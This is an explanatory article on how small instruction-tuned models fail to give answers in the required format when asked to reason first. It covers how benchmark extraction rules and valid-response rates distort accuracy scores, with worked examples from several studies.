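# Format-compliance failures when small instruction-tuned models are asked to reason step by step

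## How a written reply becomes a benchmark score

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions with known answers, and a language model's score is usually the share it gets right. Because models answer in free text, a program has to find the answer in each of thousands of replies. If it finds none, the question normally scores zero, even if the model had worked out the correct answer. A format-compliance failure is a reply whose answer is not in the form the prompt asked for. Small models, here meaning those with up to about 10 billion parameters (the numerical weights that training adjusts), are especially prone to such failures, and asking them to reason in writing first often makes the failures more common.

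A language model writes text one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time. Developers first train it to continue all kinds of text, then train it on requests and suitable responses. The result is an instruction-tuned model, also known as a chat or instruct model.

### One question from prompt to score

Yu, Kong and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning*, asked 32 models how much responsibility or blame people in short stories deserve. In one story, a general orders an artillery strike on either of two abandoned buildings and lets a platoon leader choose which. Workers are cleaning inside one of them, which the platoon leader knows but the general does not. The platoon leader orders the strike on that building, and the workers are harmed. The prompt allows four answers, or labels, for how much blame the general deserves: high, medium, low and no. In a multiple-choice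 exam, the labels would be letters.

The models received this question in several versions. A direct prompt told them to give only the final answer. A chain-of-thought prompt, which asks a model to write out its reasoning, told them to work through the scenario step by step first. Both required the label inside `\boxed{}`, a typesetting command that draws a frame around a result.

An extraction rule then finds the answer in the reply. Yu and colleagues' rule checks the boxed expressions from last to first and returns the first one it finds that contains a label. This order matters with reasoning because the model may box a first guess and later revise it. If no box contains a label, the rule uses the last label word that stands alone anywhere in the reply. If there is none, the reply is an invalid response, meaning that the rule obtains no allowed answer from it. A reply ending in `\boxed{low}`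 yields "low", which the program compares with the label on which two psychology experts had independently agreed.

The 1-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 gave a valid answer to every question about blame with the direct prompt, but to only 83.26% of them with the chain-of-thought prompt. The 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3 gave valid answers to all of them with both prompts, so not every small model fails this way.

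Evaluators could avoid extraction by appending each possible answer to the prompt and checking which one the model rates as most probable, but this can lower scores. In *BERT-as-a-Judge*, Gisserot-Boukhlef, Boizard and colleagues (2026) compared this method with written replies on 36 instruction-tuned models. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering many school and university subjects, the models averaged 39.9% with the probability method and 62.0% when they could write a reply and reason before answering.

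### Replies without a usable answer

Some replies never reach a conclusion. The model weighs the general's ignorance against his rank without deciding, or gives a conditional verdict. *AMEL* (2026), a study of how earlier messages affect models' judgments, obtained no yes-or-no label from 7.09% of 84,088 replies. About two thirds of these came from two models, neither of them small, that tended to write long "This depends on" answers.

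Other replies reach a conclusion but don't use the expected words. For example, "The general carries little blame" is close in meaning to "low" but doesn't contain the word. This also happens in multiple-choice tests when a model writes out the text of an option and omits its letter. A program that searches for a letter can't match that text to the option, though a human reader can do so immediately.

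A reply may also contain several conclusions, with nothing to mark which one is final. *Do LLMs Overthink Basic Math Reasoning?* (2025) found this to be the most common problem among the replies its parser could not handle, with 47% giving contradictory answers. Another 31% had the answer somewhere in thousands of tokens without a clear marker, and 22% had degenerated into endless repetition, for instance of one character. These shares are rough at best, because the parser failed on only 1.3% of replies, which would be six or seven in the hand-checked sample of 500.

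Replies can also lack a required field or tag. When *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) asked a model for a character trait between two answer tags, the model repeated the instruction, chose "bravery", and then left out the tags. Each additional field is another chance to fail. *Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models* (2025) asked for both an answer and a confidence level, and lost 17% of replies on average because its text patterns missed one or the other.

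Truncated replies, which are cut off at the maximum number of tokens, often contain no answer. But a model that writes its answer line before reaching the limit has still given a valid response, and a reply can also end on its own without a scorable answer. Yang and Hou (2026), in *Accuracy Hides How Language Models Fail*, therefore record separately why a reply ended and whether it contained a readable answer.

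The model may refuse to judge the general, or the company that runs the model may block the reply with a safety filter. *Humanity's First Exam* (2026) counts blocked replies separately from wrong answers and truncations. It also has a category for evaluation software errors, such as an exhausted usage quota, which is not evidence about the model but can be mistaken for a missing answer in a careless tally.

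### Clear answers that the rule misses or misreads

Sometimes a reply states its answer clearly, but the extraction rule rejects it. In *Towards Robust Numerical Claim Verification*, Aarnes and Setty (2026) had the 8-billion-parameter model Qwen3 check claims containing numbers against evidence and reply with only a short data field containing the label true or false. Under one prompt, which included worked counterexamples, their strict rule rejected 3,599 of 6,175 replies. But 96.8% of the rejected replies contained a correctly formatted field, typically followed by a paragraph of reasoning. A rule that accepted the field anywhere in the reply cut the failure rate from 58.3% to 1.9%.

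Whether to blame the model or the rule here is partly a matter of taste. A program that needs the bare field would fail on the extra paragraph, so the strict rule measures format compliance, which matters in practice, rather than the ability to check claims.

Misreading is harder to notice because the rule returns an allowed answer, but not the one the model gave. For GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, the model-training library XTuner has a strict rule that requires a number after four hash signs and a flexible rule that takes the last number in the reply. Given "She earns 18 dollars, 3 more than yesterday", the flexible rule returns 3 instead of 18. Yu and colleagues' fallback has a similar weakness, since "no" is both a label and an everyday word. An unfinished analysis containing "the general had no way of knowing" could count as a valid verdict of no blame.

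A missed answer lowers the valid-response rate, which is the share of all replies from which the rule extracts an allowed answer. A misread answer still counts as valid, so it doesn't lower that rate, but it usually lowers accuracy.

An answer can be extracted correctly and still fail the comparison with the reference. Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues show a reply by the 7-billion-parameter Falcon 3 that ends with the right result, 45, after the required words "Final answer:". The model had put the number in a box, so it did not match the plain reference. To measure the effect of such errors, they compared pattern-based scores with the verdicts of a larger model, which agreed with human annotators in 97.5% of 3,212 checks. On questions about a given passage, the pattern-based score of the 1-billion-parameter Llama 3 was 23.9 points lower, 18.1 of them because the pattern found nothing. The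 8-billion-parameter version had a similar gap on multiple-choice questions, 23.3 points, but failed extraction explains only 0.9 of those, and the rest arose in the comparison. If an evaluator also checks the extracted text against the list of labels, some of these replies count as invalid rather than wrong.

When a text pattern cannot read a reply, a common remedy is to add a second stage. *Promptception* (2025) passes such replies to another language model, GPT-4o mini, and marks any that remain unresolved as incorrect. This recovers answers in unusual wording but makes the score depend on how GPT-4o mini interprets them.

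### Three rates

Suppose a benchmark has N questions, the extraction rule obtains an allowed answer from n of the replies, and c of those answers are correct. Three rates follow:

- the valid-response rate, V = n / N
- conditional accuracy, A = c / n, which looks at valid responses only
- strict accuracy, S = c / N, which treats every invalid response as wrong

Multiplying the first two cancels n:

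V × A = (n / N) × (c / n) = c / N = S

Strict accuracy is therefore the product of how often the model gives a readable answer and how often such an answer is right. (If no reply is valid, S is zero and A has no value.)

Aarnes and Setty's figures show how far apart these rates can be. On 750 English claims, Qwen3 8B without further training gave a valid verdict 469 times, and 447 of those verdicts were correct. The share of valid verdicts (V) is therefore 62.5%, the accuracy among valid verdicts (A) is 95.3%, and the share of all claims judged correctly (S) is 59.6%. Someone who saw only S might think the model was barely better than a coin toss at telling true claims from false ones.

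The invalid replies make up a share 1 − V of the total. If every reply had been readable, accuracy would be between S, where all the invalid replies contained wrong answers, and S + (1 − V), where they all contained right ones. This assumes that the rule read the valid replies correctly. For Qwen3 8B, the range is 59.6% to 97.1%, which is too wide to be of much use.

When few replies are invalid, the bounds can be narrow enough to support a conclusion. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) had seven models judge answers, and the smallest gave unreadable output in 23% of ratings. The choice between counting unreadable ratings as positive, counting them as negative or dropping them changed the error rate by at most 6.1 percentage points, and by less than 2 points for five of the seven models. *AMEL* bounded a difference between conditions in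 the same way, filling in every missing answer to push the difference as far as possible in one direction and then the other. As *AMEL* notes, neither extreme is plausible. The bounds give the range of possible results, with little indication of which results are likely.

Evaluators who report S usually want to keep the denominator fixed. *JMed48k* (2026), a benchmark of Japanese medical licensing questions, counts refusals and unreadable replies as wrong so that no model can raise its score by skipping difficult items. *ABCD* (2026) instead substitutes a random answer when its patterns find none. On two-choice questions, this would mark half of the invalid replies correct on average.

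### An invented example

In this invented example, a small model answers 1,000 two-choice questions, once with a direct prompt and once with a prompt that asks for reasoning first.

| | Direct prompt | Reasoning prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Valid responses | 980 | 700 |
| Correct answers | 588 | 525 |
| Valid-response rate V | 98% | 70% |
| Conditional accuracy A | 60% | 75% |
| Strict accuracy S | 58.8% | 52.5% |
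| Bounds on accuracy | 58.8% to 60.8% | 52.5% to 82.5% |

Reasoning raises conditional accuracy by 15 points but lowers strict accuracy by 6.3 points. The bounds do not show which prompt is more accurate, because the range for the reasoning prompt contains the whole range for the direct prompt.

It is possible to divide the 6.3-point fall between the two factors. With 1 for the direct prompt and 2 for the reasoning prompt, the change in strict accuracy is

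S₂ − S₁ = (V₂ − V₁) × (A₁ + A₂)/2 + (A₂ − A₁) × (V₁ + V₂)/2

The first term is the contribution from validity. The valid-response rate V falls by 0.28, and multiplying this by the mean of the two conditional accuracies, 0.675, gives −18.9 points. The second term is the contribution from correctness. The conditional accuracy A rises by 0.15, and multiplying this by the mean valid-response rate, 0.84, gives +12.6 points. The two terms sum to −6.3 points.

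Weighting each change by the direct prompt's values instead of the means gives parts of −16.8 and +14.7 and leaves 4.2 points of the loss unassigned, because they arise from both factors changing at once. Using the means splits those points equally between the two parts. The decomposition does not predict what fixing the format would achieve. If a better format brought V back to 98%, the recovered answers might be right more or less often than 75% of the time.

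Yu and colleagues report conditional accuracy, and their figures for the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 on responsibility show a milder version of the same conflict. Reasoning raises A from 36.07% to 39.90%, but V drops from 100% to 87.83%, so S falls to about 35.0%.

### When the valid replies belong to easier questions

Conditional accuracy shows the model's ability apart from formatting trouble only if invalid replies occur at random. They may instead cluster on hard questions, where a model reasons longer, revises its answer or loses track of the problem. The valid replies then come from an easier set of questions than the full benchmark.

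Evidence of this comes from a Spanish test set that Aarnes and Setty used. Qwen3 8B gave a valid verdict on 9,090 of 16,460 claims. A further-trained version of the model gave one on every claim, so its accuracy can be used to gauge how hard the claims were. It was right on 98.77% of the 9,090 claims and 97.36% of the whole set, which implies about 95.6% on the other 7,370. Its error rate was therefore more than three times as high on the claims where the original model gave no valid verdict.

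The bias can lower a model's score as well as raise it. When Aarnes and Setty relaxed their strict rule for the prompt with counterexamples, average accuracy on claims made false by changing a number rose from 72.20% to 78.50%, because the strict rule had been discarding correct answers. On reworded claims that were still true, accuracy fell from 79.05% to 71.50%, because the answers it had discarded there were wrong.

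A fairer comparison of two prompts uses only the questions that the model answered validly with both. Suppose that in the invented example there are 690 of these, and that the model gets 518 of them (75.1%) right with the reasoning prompt. With the direct prompt, it also gives valid answers to 290 questions that it failed to answer validly with the reasoning prompt. If those questions are so hard that the model does no better than guessing, it gets 145 of them right. Its remaining 443 correct answers with the direct prompt are then among the shared 690, for a score of 64.2%. The advantage of reasoning shrinks from 15 points to about 11. It could shrink further only if the model did worse than chance on the 290 with the direct prompt, as can happen with questions designed to mislead.

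Aarnes and Setty made this kind of comparison between models on their English claims. When each model was scored on its own valid replies, the original Qwen3 8B led the further-trained version by 2.11 points. On the 469 claims that both models answered validly, the lead was 1.07 points, which chance could easily produce (p = 0.511). Using a shared set removes the unequal choice of questions, but the set is still selected. In the invented example, it leaves out 310 of the 1,000 questions, and if those are the hard ones, the 11-point advantage may not extend to them.

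## Yes-or-no questions with the reasons given before or after the answer

In *Reasoning Capabilities and Invariability of Large Language Models*, Raganato, Peñaloza and colleagues (2025) gave models the same yes-or-no questions with prompts that asked for written reasons either before or after the answer. Most of the small models scored lower when the reasons came first. Four models from two families scored between 20% and 29%, while answering "no" every time would have scored 51%.

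### The questions and the prompts

The test has 108 basic questions about geometric figures. Raganato and colleagues chose this subject so that models would have to work from the facts in the question rather than from what they had learned about the world. One question states that every triangle is green and asks whether all green figures must therefore be triangles, to which the correct answer is no. Others involve counting. For example, if every triangle has a green side, a blue side and a red side, no triangle can have three green sides.

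Each of the 108 basic questions comes in four versions, making 432 questions in all. The first version is plain, and the second adds how many sides each kind of figure has. The third replaces the names of the figures with invented words such as "marmal" and defines them. The fourth mostly repeats the first but negates the final question, which flips the right answer. Each model answered all 432 questions three times with different random seeds, giving 1,296 replies per prompt. The right answer is "no" for 55 of the 108 basic questions, so the baseline of always answering "no" scores 50.93%.

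Raganato and colleagues gave 24 models a direct prompt that ended with "Answer with yes or no only." They then gave two reasoning prompts to 22 of these models, leaving out the two open models with 70 billion or more parameters for lack of computing resources. One reasoning prompt was "Provide the rationale before answering", followed by "and then give the answer with yes or no only", which places the label at the very end of the reply. The other was "Answer with yes or no only. Then provide the rationale of the answer", which places it at the very beginning.

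The extraction rule required a direct reply to start with "yes" or "no", and a reply with the reasons first to end with one of them. Raganato and colleagues call all other replies void and count them as wrong, so their figures are strict accuracies.

### How the order changed the scores

These are the results for 11 of the 22 models, in percent:

| Model | Parameters | Direct | Reasons first | Reasons after |
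|---|---|---|---|---|
| StableLM 2 | 1.6 billion | 38.4 | 22.5 | 58.1 |
| RecurrentGemma | 2 billion | 68.0 | 48.4 | 66.7 |
| Phi-3 mini | 3.8 billion | 65.3 | 48.3 | 56.5 |
| Qwen1.5 | 4 billion | 56.4 | 51.2 | 57.8 |
| Llama 2 | 7 billion | 53.9 | 21.8 | 61.2 |
| Gemma 1.1 | 7 billion | 46.8 | 53.8 | 49.2 |
| Llama 3 | 8 billion | 59.5 | 58.1 | 60.5 |
| StableLM 2 | 12 billion | 39.4 | 20.9 | 49.3 |
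| Llama 2 | 13 billion | 56.6 | 28.2 | 51.2 |
| Yi 1.5 | 34 billion | 50.4 | 58.6 | 53.0 |
| GPT-4 | not public | 72.3 | 74.9 | 72.9 |

Fourteen of the 22 models have up to 10 billion parameters. Ten of them scored lower with the reasons first than with the direct prompt, and the fourteen lost an average of 7.9 points. But the changes varied widely, and few were close to the average. Llama 2 7B lost 32 points, while Llama 3 8B, a newer model of almost the same size from the same company, lost 1.4. Gemma 1.1 7B gained 7.

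Some of the smaller differences may be noise. Raganato and colleagues give a margin of error of about 2.7 points for most scores, calculated as if the 1,296 replies were independent. But the replies come from three passes over the same 432 questions, and the passes gave very similar scores. With 432 independent questions, the margin would be about 4.7 points, so the 5-point loss of Qwen1.5 4B is hard to distinguish from no change. The losses of Llama 2 and StableLM are far too large to be noise.

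Raganato and colleagues presented the work at a conference in December 2024, and the results describe models from that year and the year before.

### Do invalid replies explain the losses?

Raganato and colleagues attribute part of the drop in scores to invalid replies, meaning those that did not end in "yes" or "no". They name six models for which around 20% of replies were invalid when the reasons came first. Two calculations show how much of the drop a 20% rate would explain. Strict accuracy is the valid-response rate times conditional accuracy, so dividing each score by 0.8 gives the accuracy among valid replies. Adding 20 percentage points to each score gives the result if every invalid reply had contained the right answer.

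| Model | Direct | Reasons first | Accuracy among valid replies, if 20% are invalid | Score if all invalid replies were right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3 mini 3.8B | 65.3 | 48.3 | 60.4 | 68.3 |
| Phi-3 small 7B | 67.4 | 53.8 | 67.2 | 73.8 |
| Yi 1.5 9B | 59.3 | 47.1 | 58.8 | 67.1 |
| StableLM 2 1.6B | 38.4 | 22.5 | 28.1 | 42.5 |
| Llama 2 7B | 53.9 | 21.8 | 27.2 | 41.8 |
| StableLM 2 12B | 39.4 | 20.9 | 26.1 | 40.9 |

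Format failures explain most of the accuracy loss in the first three models. They account for nearly all of it in Phi-3 small and Yi 1.5 9B, whose valid replies were about as accurate as with the direct prompt, and for about 12 of the 17 points that Phi-3 mini lost.

That is not true of the other three models. Llama 2 7B would have been right in only 27% of its valid replies to yes-or-no questions. Raganato and colleagues acknowledge that performance "degraded greatly" even after allowing for invalid answers, but do not discuss how odd it is for accuracy to be this far below 50%.

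The same arithmetic gives sensible results for StableLM with the direct prompt, where around 30% of replies were void, according to a footnote in the paper. Dividing the two direct scores by 0.7 gives about 55% and 56%. When Raganato and colleagues put six worked examples into the prompt, the void answers disappeared and the scores rose to 53.3% and 52.6%, close to those estimates.

The footnote also says that only StableLM models had this problem in any of the experiments, which contradicts the list of six models that includes Phi-3, Yi and Llama 2. It may have been written before the reasoning test, which the paper describes as an additional one. Either way, the published void rates are not precise enough to rely on heavily.

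### Accuracy below chance

A model that guesses or always gives the same answer scores about 50% on a two-choice test with balanced answers. Llama 2 7B's 27% is too low to be explained by chance. If 20% of its replies were invalid, about 346 of the 432 questions got valid replies, and guessing on that many questions would normally score within about 5 points of 50%.

One possible cause is that the extraction rule misread the endings. A similar error affected *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts*, a 2026 preprint that originally reported that reasoning lowered three models' scores by 28 to 38 points on MMLU, a multiple-choice test, and by 56 to 67 points on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions. Its rule took the first standalone capital letter from A to D as the answer. In replies with reasoning, this was usually the "(A)" in a list of the options, so the rule recorded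 A regardless of the model's final answer. With a corrected rule, the effect of reasoning ranged from no change to a gain of 4.6 points.

The rule for extracting answers took two rounds to fix. After the first, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model still seemed to lose 17.9 points on ARC-Challenge, partly because the rule ignored capitalization and accepted the "a" in phrases like "a balanced equation" as an answer. After the second, the loss was exactly zero.

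An error of this kind pulls scores towards chance, however, and not below it. A rule that always returned "no" would give Llama 2 7B a score of 51%. Suppose instead that the rule replaced a share m of the model's answers with random ones. If the model's true accuracy is A, the measured accuracy is

(1 − m) × A + m × 0.5

which always lies between A and 50%. Even a rule that reversed every answer would not be enough. If the model were right 54% of the time, as with the direct prompt, reversal would give 46%. To get down to 27%, the misreading would have to fall mainly on correct answers.

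Llama 2 7B may have reasoned its way to the wrong answer most of the time, but only if its errors were remarkably consistent. Questions that invite a particular mistake can produce such errors. A model that confused "is it certain" with "can there be" might say "yes" to things that are merely possible and "no" to things that are possible but not certain. Taking the opposite of each valid answer from Llama 2 7B would give the right answer about 73% of the time, close to GPT-4's best score. The model showed no such pattern with the other two prompts, and its scores on the four versions of the questions were all between 19% and 24%.

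The simplest explanation is that far more than 20% of the replies had no readable answer. If the valid replies were at chance level, the invalid share u would follow from

(1 − u) × 0.5 = 0.2175

which gives u = 56.5%. The corresponding figures for the two StableLM models are 55% and 58%. It does not help much to read "around 20%" as an average over the six models, because these three alone would bring the average to 28% even if the other three had no invalid replies.

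The scoring may also have marked some replies wrong without counting them as invalid. A reply that closes with "No, it is not certain" gives a clear answer but does not end with it, so a rule could extract the whole sentence and fail to match it with "no". Llama 2 13B's score of 28.2% is some evidence that the count of invalid replies is incomplete. If its valid replies were at chance level, 44% of its replies would have to be invalid to produce that score, yet it is not among the six models that Raganato and colleagues name.

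The paper does not give the code for its extraction rule or the maximum reply length, so many replies may also have been cut off before the model reached its answer. Reading fifty of the "wrong" replies from Llama 2 7B would probably show why they were marked wrong.

This calculation can be applied to other experiments because it needs only a published score. On a test with k equally common labels, a strict accuracy S below 1/k implies that at least 1 − k × S of the replies were invalid, as long as the valid ones were no worse than guesses. Yi 1.5 6B scored 40.8% with the reasons first, which gives a minimum of 18% invalid replies. A score above chance does not rule out a high rate of invalid replies. Phi-3 small scored 53.8%, and around 20% of its replies were still invalid.

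### An earlier attempt to adjust for unclear answers

Lee and Lim (2024) had encountered the same difficulty in *Language Models Don't Learn the Physical Manifestation of Language*, which tested models on ten tasks that depend on how text looks or sounds, such as recognising palindromes or rhymes. A model sees examples labelled A or B, has to infer the rule, and then labels a new item. Each task has 200 items, half of them A and half B.

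In the reasoning part of the study, four models received 14 examples and wrote out their reasoning before answering. Another language model then classified each reply as pointing to A or B. Sometimes the reasoning led to neither, so Lee and Lim reported both an "average accuracy" and an "adjusted accuracy".

In one description, the adjustment leaves out the replies that the second model could not interpret, which makes the result a conditional accuracy. In the other, it deals with replies that had the correct answer but not as a single letter, which suggests giving credit for them. The two methods can produce considerably different results. If 100 of 200 replies are right, 60 are wrong and 40 are unclear, leaving out the unclear ones gives 62.5%, while counting ten of them as right and the rest as wrong gives 55%.

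Reasoning generally lowered accuracy in this study, and missing answer letters were only part of the reason. In one task, the correct label depended on whether the text ended in a punctuation mark. Given "Kangaroo in the park Umbrella.", the model Command wrote about nature, tranquillity and indoor activities, then chose B. The reply was readable, but the correct label was A.

Small open models do not appear in the main results. Lee and Lim excluded Llama 7B, Mistral and several others because they almost never answered with A or B, even when the prompt asked for only one letter. They took this as a failure to understand the task, and described many of the replies as irrelevant or off-topic. But they limited replies to five tokens in the tests without reasoning. A model that began with a few words of introduction would have reached the limit before giving the letter, so the limit may have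 contributed to the exclusions.

Nous Hermes Yi 34B was not excluded, although it scored below chance, as Llama 2 did. It averaged 30.7% over the ten tasks and scored 4% on palindromes, where guessing would give 50%. By the calculation above, at least 39% of its replies overall and 92% of those on palindromes were probably invalid. LLaVA 34B, which adds image input to the same model, averaged 54.9%. Lee and Lim think the improvement came from better instruction-following rather than from the images.

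### Why the position of the label matters

If the label comes first, the model writes it immediately after the instruction, so the extraction rule will still find a "yes" or "no" at the start even if the reasons drift off topic, contradict the label or exceed the length limit. If the label comes last, the model has to return to the required format after writing ordinary prose, and do so before the reply ends.

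The StableLM results fit this account. The 1.6-billion-parameter model scored 38.4% with the direct prompt and 58.1% when it gave its reasons after the answer. If 30% of its replies had still been void, it would have been right in 83% of the others, well above GPT-4, so it must have started with a label much more often. Perhaps the model tended to explain its answers even when the direct prompt allowed only "yes" or "no", and followed the format more often once it was allowed to explain afterwards.

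*Evaluating Explanation-Driven Vision-Language Reasoning via Generation Order Interventions* (2026) found a similar difference in models that answer questions about images. When the explanation came first, Qwen-VL often wrapped its answer in a block of code or replied that none of the options applied. When asked to choose between two numbered captions, it sometimes wrote its own. With the answer first, the models usually gave a clean single letter, although long replies and repeated fragments still occurred.

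The drawback of this protection is that the written reasons cannot have informed the answer. As *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026) explains, a model that has to begin with its conclusion commits to an answer before it writes any reasoning. The reasons may justify the answer well, but the model would have given the same label if the reply had stopped after one word. An evaluator therefore cannot use this prompt to find out whether step-by-step reasoning improves accuracy.

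Reasons given after the answer come too late to affect it, so these scores should be close to those with the direct prompt, apart from any effect of the changed wording. They mostly are. Thirteen of the 22 models scored higher and nine lower. Raganato and colleagues describe the gains as not significant in their introduction and as mostly significant in their results. By their margins of error, only the gains of Llama 2 7B and the two StableLM models are clear. Phi-3 mini had an equally clear loss of 8.8 points. These changes must come from the different instruction, including its effect on how often the model began with a label.

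Reasons given before the answer can influence it, but they won't necessarily do so. *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* cites experiments that made models answer before they had finished reasoning. On questions that depend mainly on knowledge, the models often had their answer already, and the rest of the reasoning only supported it.

Models large enough to have little trouble with format are also not always more accurate when they give the reasons first. *Retrieving Versus Understanding Extractive Evidence in Few-Shot Learning* (2025) tested GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 on labelling texts and justifying the label. The order made a significant difference for GPT-4 on three of five datasets, mostly in favour of giving the label first, but no significant difference for Gemini 1.5.

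*PRISM-Bench* (2025), a set of visual puzzles that includes finding the first mistake in a chain of reasoning, also compared answering directly with reasoning first. Reasoning first helped some models and hurt others. Replies took much longer to generate, and some models reached the length limit before giving an answer. For these reasons, the benchmark uses direct answers for its main results.

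## How often models miss the label when no reasoning is requested

An invalid reply to a reasoning prompt is evidence against reasoning only if the model would have given a valid reply without reasoning. In the geometric-figure test, the StableLM models missed the label in around 30% of replies to a prompt that asked only for "yes" or "no", so reasoning can't have caused all of their failures. In other experiments, the failure rate without reasoning ranges from zero to nearly 100%, depending on the model, the labels and how strict the extraction rule is.

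### Medical questions with a ten-token limit

*Prompt Sensitivity and Answer Consistency in Small Open-Source Language Models* (Hariprasad, 2026) tested five open models with 2 to 7 billion parameters, released in 2023 or 2024, on 200 questions from each of three medical benchmarks. MedQA and MedMCQA contain exam questions with options A to D. PubMedQA gives the abstract of a research paper and asks a question with the possible answers yes, no or maybe.

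Each question came in five wordings: the original, a formal one, a simplified one, one that cast the model as a physician taking an exam, and a bare one. This gave 1,000 replies per model and benchmark. No wording asked for reasoning, and every reply stopped after at most 10 tokens. The extraction rule took the first standalone letter from A to D, or the first "yes", "no" or "maybe". These are the shares of replies in which it found no label, in percent:

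| Model | Parameters | MedQA | MedMCQA | PubMedQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 | 2 billion | 2.1 | 0.9 | 1.3 |
| Llama 3.2 | 3 billion | 0.8 | 1.5 | 2.8 |
| Phi-3 Mini | 3.8 billion | 10.5 | 4.6 | 0.0 |
| Mistral | 7 billion | 4.7 | 4.7 | 7.2 |
| Meditron | 7 billion | 22.8 | 22.4 | 99.0 |

The first four models are instruction-tuned and average 3.4%. Meditron is not instruction-tuned, because its developers trained Llama 2 further on medical papers and guidelines but never on requests and responses.

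Meditron's scores on the multiple-choice questions suggest that most of its invalid replies to them came with the original wording, whereas Hariprasad concludes that the model can't give structured answers whatever the wording. With the original wording, Meditron got only 4% of the MedQA questions right. If its valid replies were at least as accurate as guessing among the four options, at least 84% of its replies (168 of 200) were invalid. Meditron gave 228 invalid MedQA replies in total, which leaves at most 60 among the 800 replies to the other four wordings, or 7.5%. That is below Phi-3 Mini's rate. The same calculation for MedMCQA gives at most 7%.

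This doesn't mean Meditron was answering the questions. With the other four wordings, it scored between 26.5% and 30.5% on MedQA, barely above chance. An untuned model tends to continue the text it is given, and a continuation that begins "A 45-year-old woman" contains a standalone A. Medical prose rarely opens with "yes", "no" or "maybe", which may be why the same model failed almost completely on PubMedQA.

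The ten-token limit probably also explains why Phi-3 Mini scored 26.5% on MedQA when cast as a physician, against an average of 44.9% with the other wordings. Hariprasad suggests that playing a part distracts a small model from the question. But in a printed example, Phi-3 Mini answered the role-play prompt with a full sentence, "The correct answer is A: Inferior v", which ran into the limit just after the letter. A slightly longer introduction would have pushed the letter past the limit.

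If Phi-3 Mini's valid replies were as accurate with role-play as without, about 82 of the 200 role-play replies would have to be invalid to produce the lower score. The model gave 105 invalid replies on MedQA across all wordings, so invalid replies could account for the whole drop. On PubMedQA, where none of its replies were invalid, Phi-3 Mini scored 47.5% with role-play and an average of 44.9% without. Invalid rates for each wording would show whether invalid replies caused the drop, but Hariprasad reports only the totals.

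A limit of 10 tokens is reasonable for one-letter answers, but it would invalidate almost every reply to a reasoning prompt. Ten tokens are roughly enough for "Let's consider the patient's symptoms and test results". The rule would also misread some of these replies, such as by reading "There is no simple answer" as a "no" on PubMedQA. Anyone comparing prompts with and without reasoning therefore has to allow enough tokens for both, and the rates in the table are a baseline only for short, direct answers.

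### The same options with numbers, letters and Roman numerals

Models miss the label much more often under a much stricter rule. Lim and Lim (2025), in *The Atomic Instruction Gap*, asked 20 instruction-tuned models to choose an option and reply with its label only. They used questions from MMLU and MMLU-Pro, a harder version with up to ten options per question. They labeled the options with numbers (1, 2, 3, 4), letters (A, B, C, D) or Roman numerals (I, II, III, IV), without changing the questions or the text of the options.

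A reply counted as correct only if it matched the correct label exactly. On MMLU, the models averaged 63.1% with number labels, 42.2% with letters and 32.6% with Roman numerals. Llama 3.1 8B scored 65.4%, 29.1% and 2.9%, respectively.

Lim and Lim also measured the valid-response rate under this strict rule, which they call label fidelity. On MMLU-Pro it averaged 98.8% with numbers, 51.2% with letters and 44.1% with Roman numerals. The table shows it for 13 of the models, in percent:

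| Model | Parameters | Numbers | Letters | Roman numerals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 | 0.5 billion | 98.0 | 6.0 | 0.6 |
| Qwen2.5 | 3 billion | 100.0 | 7.1 | 18.5 |
| Qwen2.5 | 7 billion | 99.9 | 84.7 | 99.3 |
| Qwen2.5 | 72 billion | 100.0 | 85.2 | 69.0 |
| Llama 3.2 | 1 billion | 99.2 | 88.8 | 77.8 |
| Llama 3.2 | 3 billion | 98.4 | 90.2 | 83.7 |
| Llama 3.1 | 8 billion | 99.8 | 15.0 | 9.3 |
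| Llama 3.1 | 70 billion | 100.0 | 32.2 | 10.6 |
| Mistral v0.1 | 7 billion | 99.8 | 24.8 | 2.9 |
| Mistral v0.3 | 7 billion | 100.0 | 69.3 | 58.1 |
| Phi-3 mini | 3.8 billion | 97.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| OLMo 2 | 1 billion | 99.9 | 99.9 | 85.3 |
| OLMo 2 | 32 billion | 99.6 | 96.3 | 99.9 |

With lettered options, the models lost points because so many replies contained something other than an allowed letter. Llama 3.1 8B's conditional accuracy on MMLU-Pro was about 56% with letters and 39% with numbers, and Qwen2.5 7B's was about 48% and 41%. The valid replies with letters may have come from easier questions, but there is no sign that letters made the models worse at choosing answers.

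Lim and Lim found a similar pattern when they removed the option text and left only the labels after each question, so that a model could only guess. On MMLU, 17 models averaged 23.3% accuracy with number labels, close to the 25% expected from guessing. With letter labels they averaged 13.9%, which implies that about 44% of their replies were invalid.

Many models wrote a number instead of a letter. When Lim and Lim counted numbers as acceptable too, the rate of acceptable answers rose from 15% to 91% for Llama 3.1 8B and from 6% to 92% for Qwen2.5 0.5B. If these numbers gave the position of the chosen option, an extraction rule that turned 2 into B would have recovered most of the lost answers.

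By contrast, Phi-3 Mini almost never replied with just a letter or number, yet in the medical test it gave a readable letter about 90% of the time or more. It probably added text to the letter. In the example that Hariprasad prints, the model answered five wordings of one question, and only one reply was a letter on its own. Two others began "B: Coronary sinus", which the medical rule accepts as B but an exact match rejects. Changing the scoring rule can therefore turn a small model's replies from mostly valid to almost all invalid, even when no reasoning is requested.

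Lim and Lim compressed every model to four bits per parameter to fit it on one graphics card, which may have made some models less reliable. Their accuracy table for MMLU-Pro has errors. It gives the 14-billion-parameter Phi-3 a score of 30.5% with letters, although none of that model's replies contained an allowed letter.

### Where the preference for numbers comes from

Lim and Lim explain the preference in two ways. In discussing their main results, they suggest that instruction tuning gives models a habit of producing numbered output, which overrides the instruction in the prompt. In their introduction, they attribute the preference to pretraining, the stage before instruction tuning, and say that tuning fails to remove it.

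Their comparison of five models before and after tuning favours the second account. Tuning raised Llama 3.1 8B's score on MMLU-Pro by 4.6 points with letters and 8.1 points with numbers. Subtracting these gains from the final scores gives 3.8% with letters and 31.2% with numbers for the untuned model, so the preference for numbers existed before tuning. The untuned Qwen2.5 1.5B had a similar gap, scoring 4.6% with letters and 20.6% with numbers.

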